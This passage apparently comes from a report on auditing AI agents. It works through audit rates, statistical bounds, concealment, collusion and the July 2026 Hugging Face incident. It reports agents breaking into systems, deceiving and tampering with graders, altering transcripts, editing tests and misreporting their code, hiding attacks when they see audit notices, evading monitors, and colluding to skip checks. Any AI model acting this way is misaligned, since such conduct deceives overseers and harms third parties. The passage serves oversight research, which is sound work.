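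A good record can also mislead, because it describes the model that earned it, and an update may change how thousands of agents behave overnight. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, finds that a principal who can design the monitoring and wants lasting effort should make checks rarer and more precise over time. A platform that follows this advice should start again from the higher audit rate after every major update.

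The hardest problem is that agents can share their experience of audits. An operator with 1,000 agents can see which ones were just audited. If the platform leaves agents alone for a week after an audit, the operator can send all its false invoices through those agents. If the platform sorts agents into lenient and strict groups, the operator can send the false invoices through the lenient group and keep its other agents honest.

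Keeping one record for the whole operator closes this loophole. It also means that large operators in the lenient group are caught much sooner. A single agent violating there goes uncaught for 100 days on average, but if all 1,000 violate, a 1% audit rate catches about ten of them on the first day. False alarms accumulate just as quickly, though. If 5% of audits of honest agents produce a false alarm, an honest operator of that size would have one every two days on average and would almost always be in the strict group. The platform should therefore judge large operators by the share of audits they fail rather than by whether they have failed one.

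## What a random sample can and cannot detect

Random audits catch an operator sooner if it runs many cheating agents, and a single agent sooner if it keeps breaking the rules, because there are more violations to find.

### How soon audits catch an agent

The platform catches any one violation with probability *p* × *d*. If the platform draws every audit separately and audits err independently of one another, *k* violations all escape with probability (1 − *p* × *d*)ᵏ. The probability of catching the agent at least once is therefore

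1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ᵏ.

At the break-even audit rate of 6.25%, *p* × *d* is 5%. The platform then has a 5% chance of catching an agent that violates once, a 40% chance after ten violations and a 99.4% chance after a hundred. On average it catches an agent at the twentieth violation.

Random audits therefore suit harms that are small and repeated. If each violation does 50 in damage, the average agent does 1,000 in damage by the time it is first caught, which a platform can survive and may partly recover. Random audits are poor protection against a single, irreversible harm. If an agent sends a customer's confidential records to a stranger, there is a 95% chance that no audit detects it, and a 5% chance that an audit detects it after the stranger already has the records.

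A large enough penalty can still deter such an act, but if the records are worth 10,000 to the agent, the penalty has to be 200,000, which few operators could pay. A penalty also would not stop an agent from sending the records by mistake. Checking every irreversible action before it takes effect is safer. If 20 of the day's 10,000 actions are irreversible, checking them all costs 80. A detection probability of 0.8 would still let one violation in five through, so these checks should be more thorough than ordinary audits.

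The formula overstates the chance of catching an agent if the auditor consistently misses some kinds of violation, because repeated audits make up only for errors that vary from one audit to the next. Suppose the auditor always recognises 80% of the kinds of violation and never recognises the rest. The average detection probability is still 0.8, but the chance of catching an agent that repeats one kind of violation a hundred times is 80%, not the 99.4% the formula gives.

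### How many audits it takes to find a violation

Finding out that violations exist somewhere on the platform is much quicker than catching a particular agent. If a share *v* of all actions are violations, an audit of a random action finds one with probability *v* × *d*, and *n* audits all find nothing with probability (1 − *v* × *d*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, this has to be 5% or less, so

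*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *v* × *d*),

which is roughly 3 / (*v* × *d*) when violations are rare.

| Share of actions that are violations | Audits needed | Time at 625 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | under 2 hours |
| 1% | 373 | about 14 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,744 | 6 days |
| 0.01% | 37,446 | 60 days |

The number of actions on the platform hardly affects these figures. If 1% of actions are violations, a platform with 10 million actions a day also needs 373 audits to find one. Sampling therefore works well on large platforms, but rare violations are hard to find this way because every tenfold drop in the violation rate requires ten times as many audits.

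The 625 audits catch only a small share of violators. If 100 agents violate on a given day, the audits find about five, and the other 95 get away unless the platform can use what it learned about those five against other copies of the same model.

By the same formula, if 625 audits find no violations, the platform can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of actions were violations. That still allows for up to 60 violations a day.

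### From a sample to a bound on the violation rate

When audits find violations, the auditor can estimate the total number. At an audit rate of 6.25%, each audited action represents 16 actions, so finding five violations suggests that auditing every action would have caught 80. Dividing by the detection probability of 0.8 gives an estimated total of 100.

This also works if the audit rate varies. Suppose the platform audits a quarter of its large invoices and 3.1% of its small ones, and finds three false invoices of each kind. Each large one stands for four and each small one for about 32, so the estimate is about 108 false invoices before correcting for missed violations. Almost nine tenths of that estimate are small invoices, even though the audits found equal numbers of each kind. Reweighting removes the bias of targeted audits as long as every action has a known, nonzero chance of being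 audited.

An estimate from a sample can be too low by chance, so a cautious platform also wants an upper bound that is very likely above the true rate. The usual 95% bound assumes that the auditor fixed the number of audits in advance. A platform that checks its results every day and stops auditing once they look good breaks that assumption. If someone recomputes a standard 95% interval after each of ten equal batches of data, at least one of the intervals will miss the true value about 19% of the time.

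A bound valid at any stopping time avoids this. With 95% probability, it is correct on all days simultaneously, so the platform can check the results at any time and use them to decide whether to continue.

The idea behind such a bound comes from gambling. To rule out a 2% violation rate, an auditor can imagine a gambler who bets, action by action, that audits will find fewer violations than that rate would produce. If the rate is 2%, the bets are fair, and a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. If the gambler does reach it, the auditor can rule out 2% with 95% confidence, no matter when that happens.

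The bound is looser if the sample size is not fixed in advance. Under a formula from Zhu, Zuo and Sun's *Blindfold* (2026), a study of audits of AI agents, a day with 625 clean audits would then give the platform a bound of about 1.1% at best, compared with 0.6% for a fixed sample size.

The bound remains valid even if agents' behavior changes over time, because the bets are fair whenever the platform chooses at random which actions to audit. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a bound calculated once from old data. In simulations where the mix of attacks on an agent had changed since that data was collected, the bound from random audits was above the true rate about 99% of the time, while the old bound never was.

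### When the agent can tell that an audit is coming

The bets stop being fair if the agent knows the draw. Let μ₁ be the probability that an agent violates when the platform is going to audit the action, and μ₀ the probability when it is not. The true violation rate is a mixture of the two, *p* × μ₁ + (1 − *p*) × μ₀. But the auditor sees only audited actions, so the estimate settles at μ₁. It is too low by

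(1 − *p*) × (μ₀ − μ₁).

If an agent cannot tell audited cases from unaudited ones, it cannot treat them differently, and the bias is zero. Zhu and colleagues measure how well the agent can tell them apart by *D*, the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of anything the agent could observe before it acts. *D* is 0 if audits leave no trace and 1 if the agent can always tell, and the worst possible bias is (1 − *p*) × *D*. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for every possible agent only if *D* is zero.

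A simulation of the worst case used 500 tasks, an audit rate of 20%, and an adversary that knew which tasks would be audited. The adversary attempted the violation in 79.2% of tasks, but never in an audited one. The estimated violation rate was therefore 0.0%, and even the 95% upper bound was only 6.1%.

The effect on a real language model was much smaller. Zhu and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, office tasks in which an email or document contained malicious instructions. These told the agent to do something forbidden unless it saw an audit notice. Across 560 combinations of task and attack, the agent carried out the attack 22.1% of the time without the notice and 14.6% with it. The notice revealed exactly which tasks had been drawn for audit, but the agent made only limited use of it. At an audit rate of 20%, an estimate of the overall attack rate based on the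 audited tasks would be 6 percentage points too low.

That was still enough to make the upper bound too low. In a live run of 4,000 tasks, the bound was below the actual rate from task 2,687 onward, and it ended at 19.0% when the actual rate was 20.5%. When the same audits ran without a visible notice, the bound stayed above the actual rate throughout.

The evidence that models exploit such signs is narrow. When the malicious instructions did not mention audits, the notice reduced attacks by about 7 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect of delays caused by an audit was not significant either, even when the instructions told the agent to look out for them. The conditional instruction also made attacks less frequent overall, so an attacker who adds it gives up some successes to hide the rest. A more capable model might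 give up fewer successes, and some agents might even accept a loss to learn the outcome of the random draw.

Auditing more actions does not remove the bias. If the agent can always tell which actions will be audited and violates on all the others, reducing the bias to five percentage points requires auditing 95% of actions. More audits also tighten the bound, which does harm when the bound is around the wrong number. The experiment with gpt-4.1-mini produced the following figures.

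| Audit rate | Estimate too low by | Tasks until the bound is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 points | about 4,900 |
| 20% | 6.0 points | about 1,600 |
| 50% | 3.8 points | about 1,500 |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% cuts the bias by about a sixth but halves the margin between the estimate and the bound, so the bound fails after a third as many tasks. A platform that quadrupled its audits in response to a suspicious result would become more confident in a wrong answer.

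The simplest fix is to draw the sample after the agent acts, because the agent can't detect a decision that nobody has made yet. The public draw described earlier works this way, since an outside body publishes the random number once the day's actions are in the log. The agent may later learn that the platform audited it, but this doesn't harm the estimate if each day's draw is independent.

Sometimes the audit has to come first, for instance because it asks a person for approval or needs data that the platform may not store. The platform can then run the audit silently, or show audit notices at random whether or not an audit is taking place. If it can guarantee that *D* is at most a small number δ, it can add (1 − *p*) × δ to the bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that no tighter bound is possible using only the audit results. The guarantee has to come from the design of the system, because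 testing cannot in general rule out a leak.

An audit after the fact cannot stop an irreversible action. The platform should check every such action before it happens anyway, which leaves no random selection to keep secret.

### How reliable and costly AI reviewers are

The formulas take the detection probability and the false alarm rate as given. On a platform for AI agents, both will often depend on another AI model.

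Such reviewers faced a hard test in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the site. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 of computing.

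That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on analysing the messages. Checking a short purchase would cost far less. But the record of an agent that works for days is expensive to audit even by machine, so a platform would need a large penalty if it wanted to audit such agents only rarely.

The reviewers were also unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed. When an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR then asked a second reviewer to check, and that reviewer suggested the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

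The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so people could not easily check their work. METR could not rule out that the reviewers had lied, and about 5% of the attacking agents had been running the same model as the reviewers. METR still judged that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

METR used a random sample to check how complete its collection of transcripts was. It picked 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A sample of 100 messages is large enough for that estimate, but it could easily have missed the one message that started the attack.

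Reviewers do better on shorter records and narrower questions. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models on transcripts that people had labelled. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a test, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, since researchers had told the agents to sabotage their tasks and then removed the instructions from the transcripts. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

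Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching every case. The second point is easy to confirm. If a reviewer with those error rates for sandbagging read all 10,000 of the platform's daily actions and 1% were violations, it would flag 80 of the 100 violations and 495 honest actions, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

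The first half holds only when misbehaviour is fairly common. The reviewer flags 5.75% of actions when 1% are violations, and 5% when none are. To tell these two cases apart and be right 95% of the time in either one, the platform needs about 9,800 audits, compared with 373 if there were no false alarms. The platform also has to know the false alarm rate very accurately. If it believes the rate is 5% when it is 6%, it will estimate that 1.3% of actions are violations on a platform where there are none, however many audits it does.

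Having people check the flagged actions solves most of this. If they can reliably recognise a false alarm, 373 AI reviews are enough again, and those reviews produce only about 21 flags for people to examine before making any accusation. Checking the flags doesn't recover the violations that the AI missed.

The number of violations a random sample misses may be growing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that reviewers who see only an agent's actions perform much worse than those who can read its reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), reports that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

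*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports the institute's figures. In one test, agents tried to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which occurred in 64% of runs even though the institute tested a version of the model without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated steps.

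Reading agents' written reasoning may also become less useful to auditors. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. An audit that an agent can foresee may therefore find less evidence as well as fewer violations.

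A random audit can be more thorough than a monitor that has to watch everything, so these figures don't carry over directly. But they mean a platform has to remeasure its detection probability whenever the agents change. Suppose that probability fell from 0.8 to 0.55 without the platform noticing. The platform would keep auditing 6.25% of actions when it needed to audit about 9.1%, and if 1% of actions were violations, it would report a violation rate of 0.7%.

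## How concealment weakens audits

A violator can lower the detection probability, which so far has depended only on the auditor. For example, it can delete a record or label a forbidden payment as a permitted one. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studied offenders who spend money to avoid detection. Malik found that, because this spending is wasteful, the highest possible fine is not always the best one, unlike in Becker's analysis.

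Suppose an agent on the platform can spend 6 to hide a violation, which cuts the probability that an audit finds it from 0.8 to 0.1. If the audit rate is *p* and the penalty is 200, hiding reduces the expected penalty by *p* × 0.7 × 200, so it becomes worthwhile once *p* passes about 4.3%. The table shows what happens if agents' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20.

| Audit rate | Cheapest way to violate | Average cost of violating | Violations per day | Catches per day |
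|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | openly | 3.2 | 8,400 | 134 |
| 4% | openly | 6.4 | 6,800 | 218 |
| 5% | hidden | 7 | 6,500 | 33 |
| 10% | hidden | 8 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 20% | hidden | 10 | 5,000 | 100 |

Raising the audit rate from 4% to 5% deters 300 violations a day but leads agents to conceal the other 6,500. Audits then catch 85% fewer violations, so a platform that judged the problem by the number caught would wrongly think it had nearly solved it.

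A heavier penalty can have the same effect. At an audit rate of 4%, doubling the penalty to 400 deters 600 violations a day, but the remaining 6,200 violators now spend 37,200 on hiding. If each violation does 50 in damage, the heavier penalty prevents 30,000 in damage, which is less than the violators spend on hiding.

### More auditing, better hiding

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. In the paper's model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to put into concealing the unauthorised one. The provider commits to choosing among evaluators at random and sets the agent's training objective, including the size of the penalties.

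Their first result is that more auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide more, so the catch rate (the probability of detecting an agent that still violates) can fall. In the table, it drops from 3.2% to 0.5% when agents start hiding, then rises again because they have no better way to hide. Langlais (2008) found something similar for ordinary crime, where tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests even as people commit more crimes.

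Concealment can also harm third parties. An agent might route a forbidden payment through a stranger's account, for example, and leave the stranger to explain it. Gans and Holden show that, for this reason, an agent that keeps violating can do more harm as the audit rate rises.

### When rare audits are enough

To deter an agent that can hide, the platform has to make every level of hiding unprofitable. If hiding costs *c* and leaves a detection probability of *d*(*c*), this requires

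*p* × *F* ≥ (*g* − *c*) / *d*(*c*)

for every *c* the agent can choose. Gans and Holden call the largest value of the right-hand side the deterrence threshold. For the usual gain of 10, it is 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 if the agent can only violate openly, but (10 − 6) / 0.1 = 40 if it can hide. With a penalty of 200, the platform therefore has to audit 20% of actions instead of 6.25%.

A larger penalty brings the audit rate needed for deterrence back down. Penalties for people are limited by what they can pay and by the compensation they would want for bearing the risk, but a provider training an agent can subtract as many points as it likes. Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent cannot learn whether it will be audited before it acts, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

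The table shows how much depends on the evidence. The agent still gains 10 and pays 6 to hide.

| Detection probability after hiding | Threshold | Audit rate, penalty 200 | Audit rate, penalty 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 400 | impossible | 2% |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | impossible | 20% |
| 0 | infinite | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, an agent that spends 6 to erase all the evidence keeps a profit of 4 even if the platform audits every action and the penalty is a million. The platform then has to preserve better evidence, make hiding cost more than 10, or reduce the gain from violating to less than 6.

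Hiding may also use none of the agent's own resources because, as Gans and Holden point out, it can use the provider's, such as its computers. If that were true in the example and hiding still left a detection probability of 0.1, the threshold would rise from 40 to 100 and the platform would have to audit half of all actions.

False alarms add to the problem because a well-hidden violation looks much like an honest action. With a false alarm rate of 0.05, the right-hand side for hidden violations becomes (10 − 6) / (0.1 − 0.05), or 80. Honest agents would then lose an average of 4 per action to wrongful penalties, six times as much as when violators could not hide.

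### When an agent can learn the draw

Some agents may be able to find out whether an audit is coming. Suppose this costs *k*. The agent then violates only when no audit is coming and earns (1 − *p*) × *g* − *k* on average. To make that unprofitable, the platform needs

*p* ≥ 1 − *k* / *g*.

The penalty does not appear in this formula because an agent that knows the draw never has to pay it. If learning the draw costs 9, the platform has to audit at least 10% of actions, and if it costs 2, at least 80%. If agents could not learn the draw, a penalty of 20,000 would allow an audit rate of 0.2%. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to agents that learn the draw, as Gans and Holden conclude.

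In the agent systems that Zhu and colleagues measured, agents could freely find out whether they would be audited, so only a 100% audit rate would deter violations. A leaked sample therefore removes deterrence as well as biasing the estimated violation rate. Drawing the sample after the agent has acted prevents both problems.

Gans and Holden also consider a provider that chooses at random how to score an agent's work. Suppose a cheating solution scores 14 if the grader looks only at the answer and 4 if it also checks the method, while an honest solution scores 8 either way. If the two grading methods are equally likely, cheating scores 9 on average, so an agent that cares only about its average score cheats. The provider can train the agent to dislike uncertain scores, and a sufficiently cautious agent will choose the honest solution because its score is certain.

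Caution deters cheating only if the stricter check gives cheating a lower score than honest work. If the agent can hide its method well enough to score 8.5 even under that check, after subtracting the points it loses by hiding, no amount of caution will deter it. Greater caution may also lead the agents that still cheat to hide more.

Scores can look honest and still mislead when the grader chooses among several measures. An agent may score equally well on all of them by neglecting the work that is easiest to fake. Gans and Holden therefore advise providers to aim for the right division of real effort instead of equal scores.

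### A task with no permitted solution

Suppose a training task gives a reward of 100 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, but no permitted method can produce that answer. An agent that stops gets 0, while one that cheats gets 100 unless the grader detects it, in which case it also gets 0. Even if the probability of detection is 95%, cheating yields an average reward of 5. If cheating has no other downside, stopping is never better, and it is equally good only if detection is certain.

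The provider can change this by giving credit for stopping. The table shows how much credit is needed, first if a detected agent loses only its reward and then if it also receives a penalty of 200.

| Chance that cheating is detected | Credit needed, loss of reward only | Credit needed, additional penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 85 |
| 20% | 80 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | none |
| 95% | 5 | none |

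An agent that stops has nothing to hide. Gans and Holden credit Nussim and Tabbach (2009) with showing that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and criminals' efforts to avoid detection.

The drawback is that agents may give up too easily. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task honestly expects to earn 30 by trying, so a credit of 40 for reporting that the task cannot be solved would make it stop. The provider could check a random sample of these reports, if someone can tell whether they are true. A larger penalty for cheating also helps, because it reduces the credit needed.

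*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches similar conclusions by treating penalties in training as a form of natural selection. In its model, a penalty for detected cheating can restore honest effort on tasks that an AI system is confident it can solve. On harder tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with hidden cheating whenever hiding is less of a disadvantage than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating yields more than honest work. If a task is unsolvable and cheating and hiding both carry little disadvantage, only near-certain detection deters hidden cheating. In some cases, either rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved or withdrawing the reward for cheating avoids selecting for concealment.

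Hochberg also suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor detects less and less cheating while the independent monitor does not, the system may have learned to evade the training monitor. The comparison requires knowing how accurate each monitor is, since they can also disagree because one makes more mistakes.

### Getting agents to report their own violations

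Concealment also makes it harder to encourage self-reporting. Earlier, the platform could charge 9.9 to an agent that reported its own violation, because staying silent cost 10 on average at an audit rate of 6.25%. If the agent can hide the violation, staying silent costs only 7.25 on average. The platform would have to charge less than that to get any reports, but an agent could then break the rule, report itself and keep a profit of at least 2.75.

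Gans and Holden describe the same conflict for an agent that has already broken into a system, where a fine high enough to deter the breach may be too high to encourage disclosure. They find that a heavier penalty for continuing after the breach can resolve the conflict if continuing without leaving evidence costs the agent enough. Similarly, the platform could make hiding cost 10 on average by raising the penalty for hidden violations to about 640. But if hiding erased all the evidence, it would still cost only 6, however high the penalty.

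A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a different approach, self-incrimination, which trains an agent to produce a visible signal whenever it misbehaves. If the training works, disclosure does not depend on setting the right fine.

### The Hugging Face incident

Gans and Holden use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as their test case. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had succeeded. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks because, as METR explains, it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight*, which summarises the investigations, reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198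 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Similar behaviour had already appeared in training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task in May but had no access to the files it needed. It tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. On June 27 a security alert led staff to other agents that were exchanging messages without permission, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue.

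On July 8 an agent with an impossible task started the main message board. Within hours, the agents on it had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could simply have submitted the flags, but the published description of the benchmark led them to expect that the grader would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.

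Hundreds of agents then worked on deceiving the grader or tampering with it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into parts of the company's production systems. METR's AI reviewers labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack and marked 97 as looking for the grader's code or information about it.

The agents put great effort into concealing their cheating from a second check that did not exist. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so cheating would have earned full marks from the start.

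In Gans and Holden's analysis, two of the three conditions failed. The agents expected disqualification at worst, and could lose only the credit for the task, so on an impossible task cheating was never worse than stopping. Agents that thought they had already been disqualified expected no further penalty. The condition on the audit draw also failed, because OpenAI had set the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

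The evidence condition held, since the main violation was plain to see afterwards. Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded actions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts and that about 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations, all of them small. It found no agent that had changed an earlier part of its own transcript. METR's AI reviewers were unreliable, however, and may have missed some tampering.

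Nobody read the surviving evidence in time to stop the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, six days after the attack ended. MINT Research reports that monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running during these evaluations, and that OpenAI believes the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Giving agents credit for stopping might have prevented much of this, but perhaps not all of it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another formal model of the incident, argues that impossible tasks explain why agents joined the message board but not why they attacked Hugging Face. On its account, they already had a way to get the flags by then. An agent that expected disqualification would have stopped only if it believed it could still earn the credit after cheating.

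An agent would also have needed someone to report to. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that worked with METR on the investigation, has since set up an address where AI systems can send messages and files.

OpenAI's planned reforms address several of these weaknesses. Tighter network controls would give agents fewer ways to cheat or hide it, and monitoring their reasoning would make people more likely to see the evidence before the damage is done. The plan also covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a provider could reward stopping and set penalties larger than the reward for the task.

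### Records the agent cannot alter

The simplest protection is to keep records where the agent has no permission to change them. Nordqvist (2026) warns in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that if an agent can alter the only record of its actions, a reviewer may have no reliable account of what happened. Many systems are not ready to provide such records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) examines a security scan of six prominent open-source agent projects and argues that systems with basic security gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence.

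An operator may also want to alter the records, and it usually has more control over them than the agent does. One safeguard is to make the operator publish a hash of the records, a short code calculated from the data, before the audit draw. Any later change to the data produces a different code. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a system that works this way. The system can expose altered records, but finding records that the operator left out from the start requires outside evidence. On the platform, auditors could compare an agent's payments with its suppliers' invoices.

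The system also has to prevent repeated attempts. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching a false record, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to deter it. But suppose an operator can abandon a set of records whenever the audit selects the false one, and try again under another name. With five attempts, the operator is caught only if the audit selects the false record every time, a 1 in 100,000 chance. The penalty then has to be 99,999 times the gain. Counting every abandoned set as a failed audit removes this advantage, as long as the auditor can link the attempts to the same operator.

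Agents can conceal rule-breaking even when their logs are complete. In the experiment described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents wrote code and could not tamper with their logs. Some broke the rules by writing code for particular cases instead of solving the general problem, or by editing the tests. They concealed this in their reports, 22% of which described rule-breaking code as compliant, and in their code, where 33% of the solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. An auditor could see in the log exactly what the agent had written, but would still have to understand the code and not rely on the agent's report.

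Audits often combine several kinds of record, such as a bank statement and the agent's explanation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading each record by its origin and giving the whole audit the grade of the weakest record it relies on. A tamper-proof payment log would therefore not improve an audit's grade if the finding also depended on the agent's explanation.

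### Where the model may not apply

A platform usually has less power than the provider in Gans and Holden's model. It cannot rewrite an agent's objective and can only impose penalties such as fines or suspensions, so what operators can pay again limits the penalty. If an agent would gain 10 from a violation, hiding it costs 6, and the largest penalty is 200, auditing every action would deter the agent only if each audit had at least a 0.02 probability of detecting the hidden violation.

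Providers may also have less power than the model assumes. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into the objective may not change which action an agent prefers. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume instead that nobody knows an agent's preferences or abilities. In their framework, an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks, and the designer has to give it reasons both to be honest about its abilities and to obey. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger penalties change the behaviour of AI agents, since Gans and Holden's model does not answer that question.

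The Hugging Face incident is also a limited test, because Gans and Holden are explaining an event that had already happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models ran with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model drove most of the activity. Agents in ordinary use may behave differently.

Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One agent that expected to be disqualified was told that it had nothing left to lose but could save hundreds of others, and it agreed to sacrifice itself. A penalty on one agent may not deter it if the group gains.

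## How links between agents change deterrence

Most violators so far have acted alone and for themselves, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Agents in a population can collude with, learn from and inform on one another, and many may be copies of one model.

### Turning a cartel against itself

Suppose two agents on the platform form a cartel to keep their prices high, which gains each of them 30. An auditor who finds evidence of the cartel in either agent's records can penalise both. At the usual audit rate of 6.25%, an auditor has a 5% chance of finding evidence in each agent's records, so the chance of finding it in at least one agent's is 9.75%. Each agent's expected penalty is then 19.5, which leaves an expected profit of 10.5. The platform could deter the cartel by raising the audit rate to 9.8%, at an extra cost of about 1,400 a day, or by giving the agents a reason to betray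 each other.

A leniency programme cancels the penalty for the first member of a cartel to confess. Suppose the confessor only has to hand back its gain, while its partner pays the usual 200. If both confess, the one treated as first is picked at random. The table gives one agent's average payoff.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | +10.5 | −170 |
| Confess, with immunity only | 0 | −85 |
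| Confess, with immunity and a reward of 100 | +100 | −35 |

With immunity only, an agent still does better to stay silent if its partner has less than an 11% chance of confessing. Above about 6%, though, it would do better not to join the cartel at all. Random audits make silence less profitable, which lowers the threshold for staying silent from 26% to 11%.

With the reward, confessing is better whatever the partner does. Both agents would confess and lose 35 on average, so neither has a reason to join. The partner's fine can fund the reward, since it makes up 170 of the 200 penalty and the other 30 is returned gain. *Divide et Impera* (Spagnolo, 2004) showed that such a programme, which gives the first informer the fines of all the others, can deter cartels completely without enormous fines. Real programmes mostly just reduce or cancel penalties. Spagnolo found that this can also deter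 cartels by making them riskier to join.

Laboratory evidence also favours rewards. In *Fines, Leniency and Reward*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) found that fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because members used the fines to punish one another. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Only rewards brought prices down to the competitive level.

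Insiders are valuable because a careful cartel can look honest from outside. According to *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a procurement cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino matched its bids to visible signs of cost, so standard cost-based tests would have missed it. But informers often know only part of what a cartel did, so a confession may be more useful for choosing whom to audit than as proof.

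### Leniency for AI agents

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) survey the tools people use against collusion and ask how to apply them to AI. In their version of leniency, the first agent to break with the others and hand over its logs escapes punishment, and later informers get less leniency. A platform could also deploy whistleblower agents, either ordinary participants that earn bounties or observers that only look for collusion. They recommend both random and targeted audits. Auditors could also replay an episode with the messages removed to see whether the agents still coordinate, which is impossible with people.

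The survey doesn't test these proposals. Idowu and colleagues expect several problems, including that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. In the example, a pair loses money this way if the reward is below the fine of 170 and the platform actually collects the fine. If the partner can avoid the fine by abandoning its account and starting again under a new name, the pair keeps the reward. The platform should therefore pay informers only after the others have paid their fines.

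Colluding agents may also retaliate by shutting informers out of later deals. The reward of 100 is less than ten days of cartel profits at 10.5 a day, so a patient agent that trusts its partner may prefer to stay silent.

Agents may also collude without recognising it as collusion, which is a harder problem because they then have nothing to confess. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents check each other's work. Each agent must read the complete log before accepting the work, but the log is too long to send, so it should always reject. The agents then learn whether each verdict was correct. Since the work usually is correct, following the rule usually counts as a mistake. In the original study by Shi and colleagues, agents started accepting each other's work unchecked in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

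In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents form this habit and then tried to end it. Deducting 10 points for every unchecked acceptance had no significant effect. Also naming the violation in a message reduced collusion from 83% to 19% of episodes for GPT-6 Luna, but only from 100% to 82% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and to 86% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Removing the cause, which was that complete logs could not get through, did work. The agents then read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. A platform that finds many agents breaking the same rule should check whether they can follow the rule before raising the penalty.

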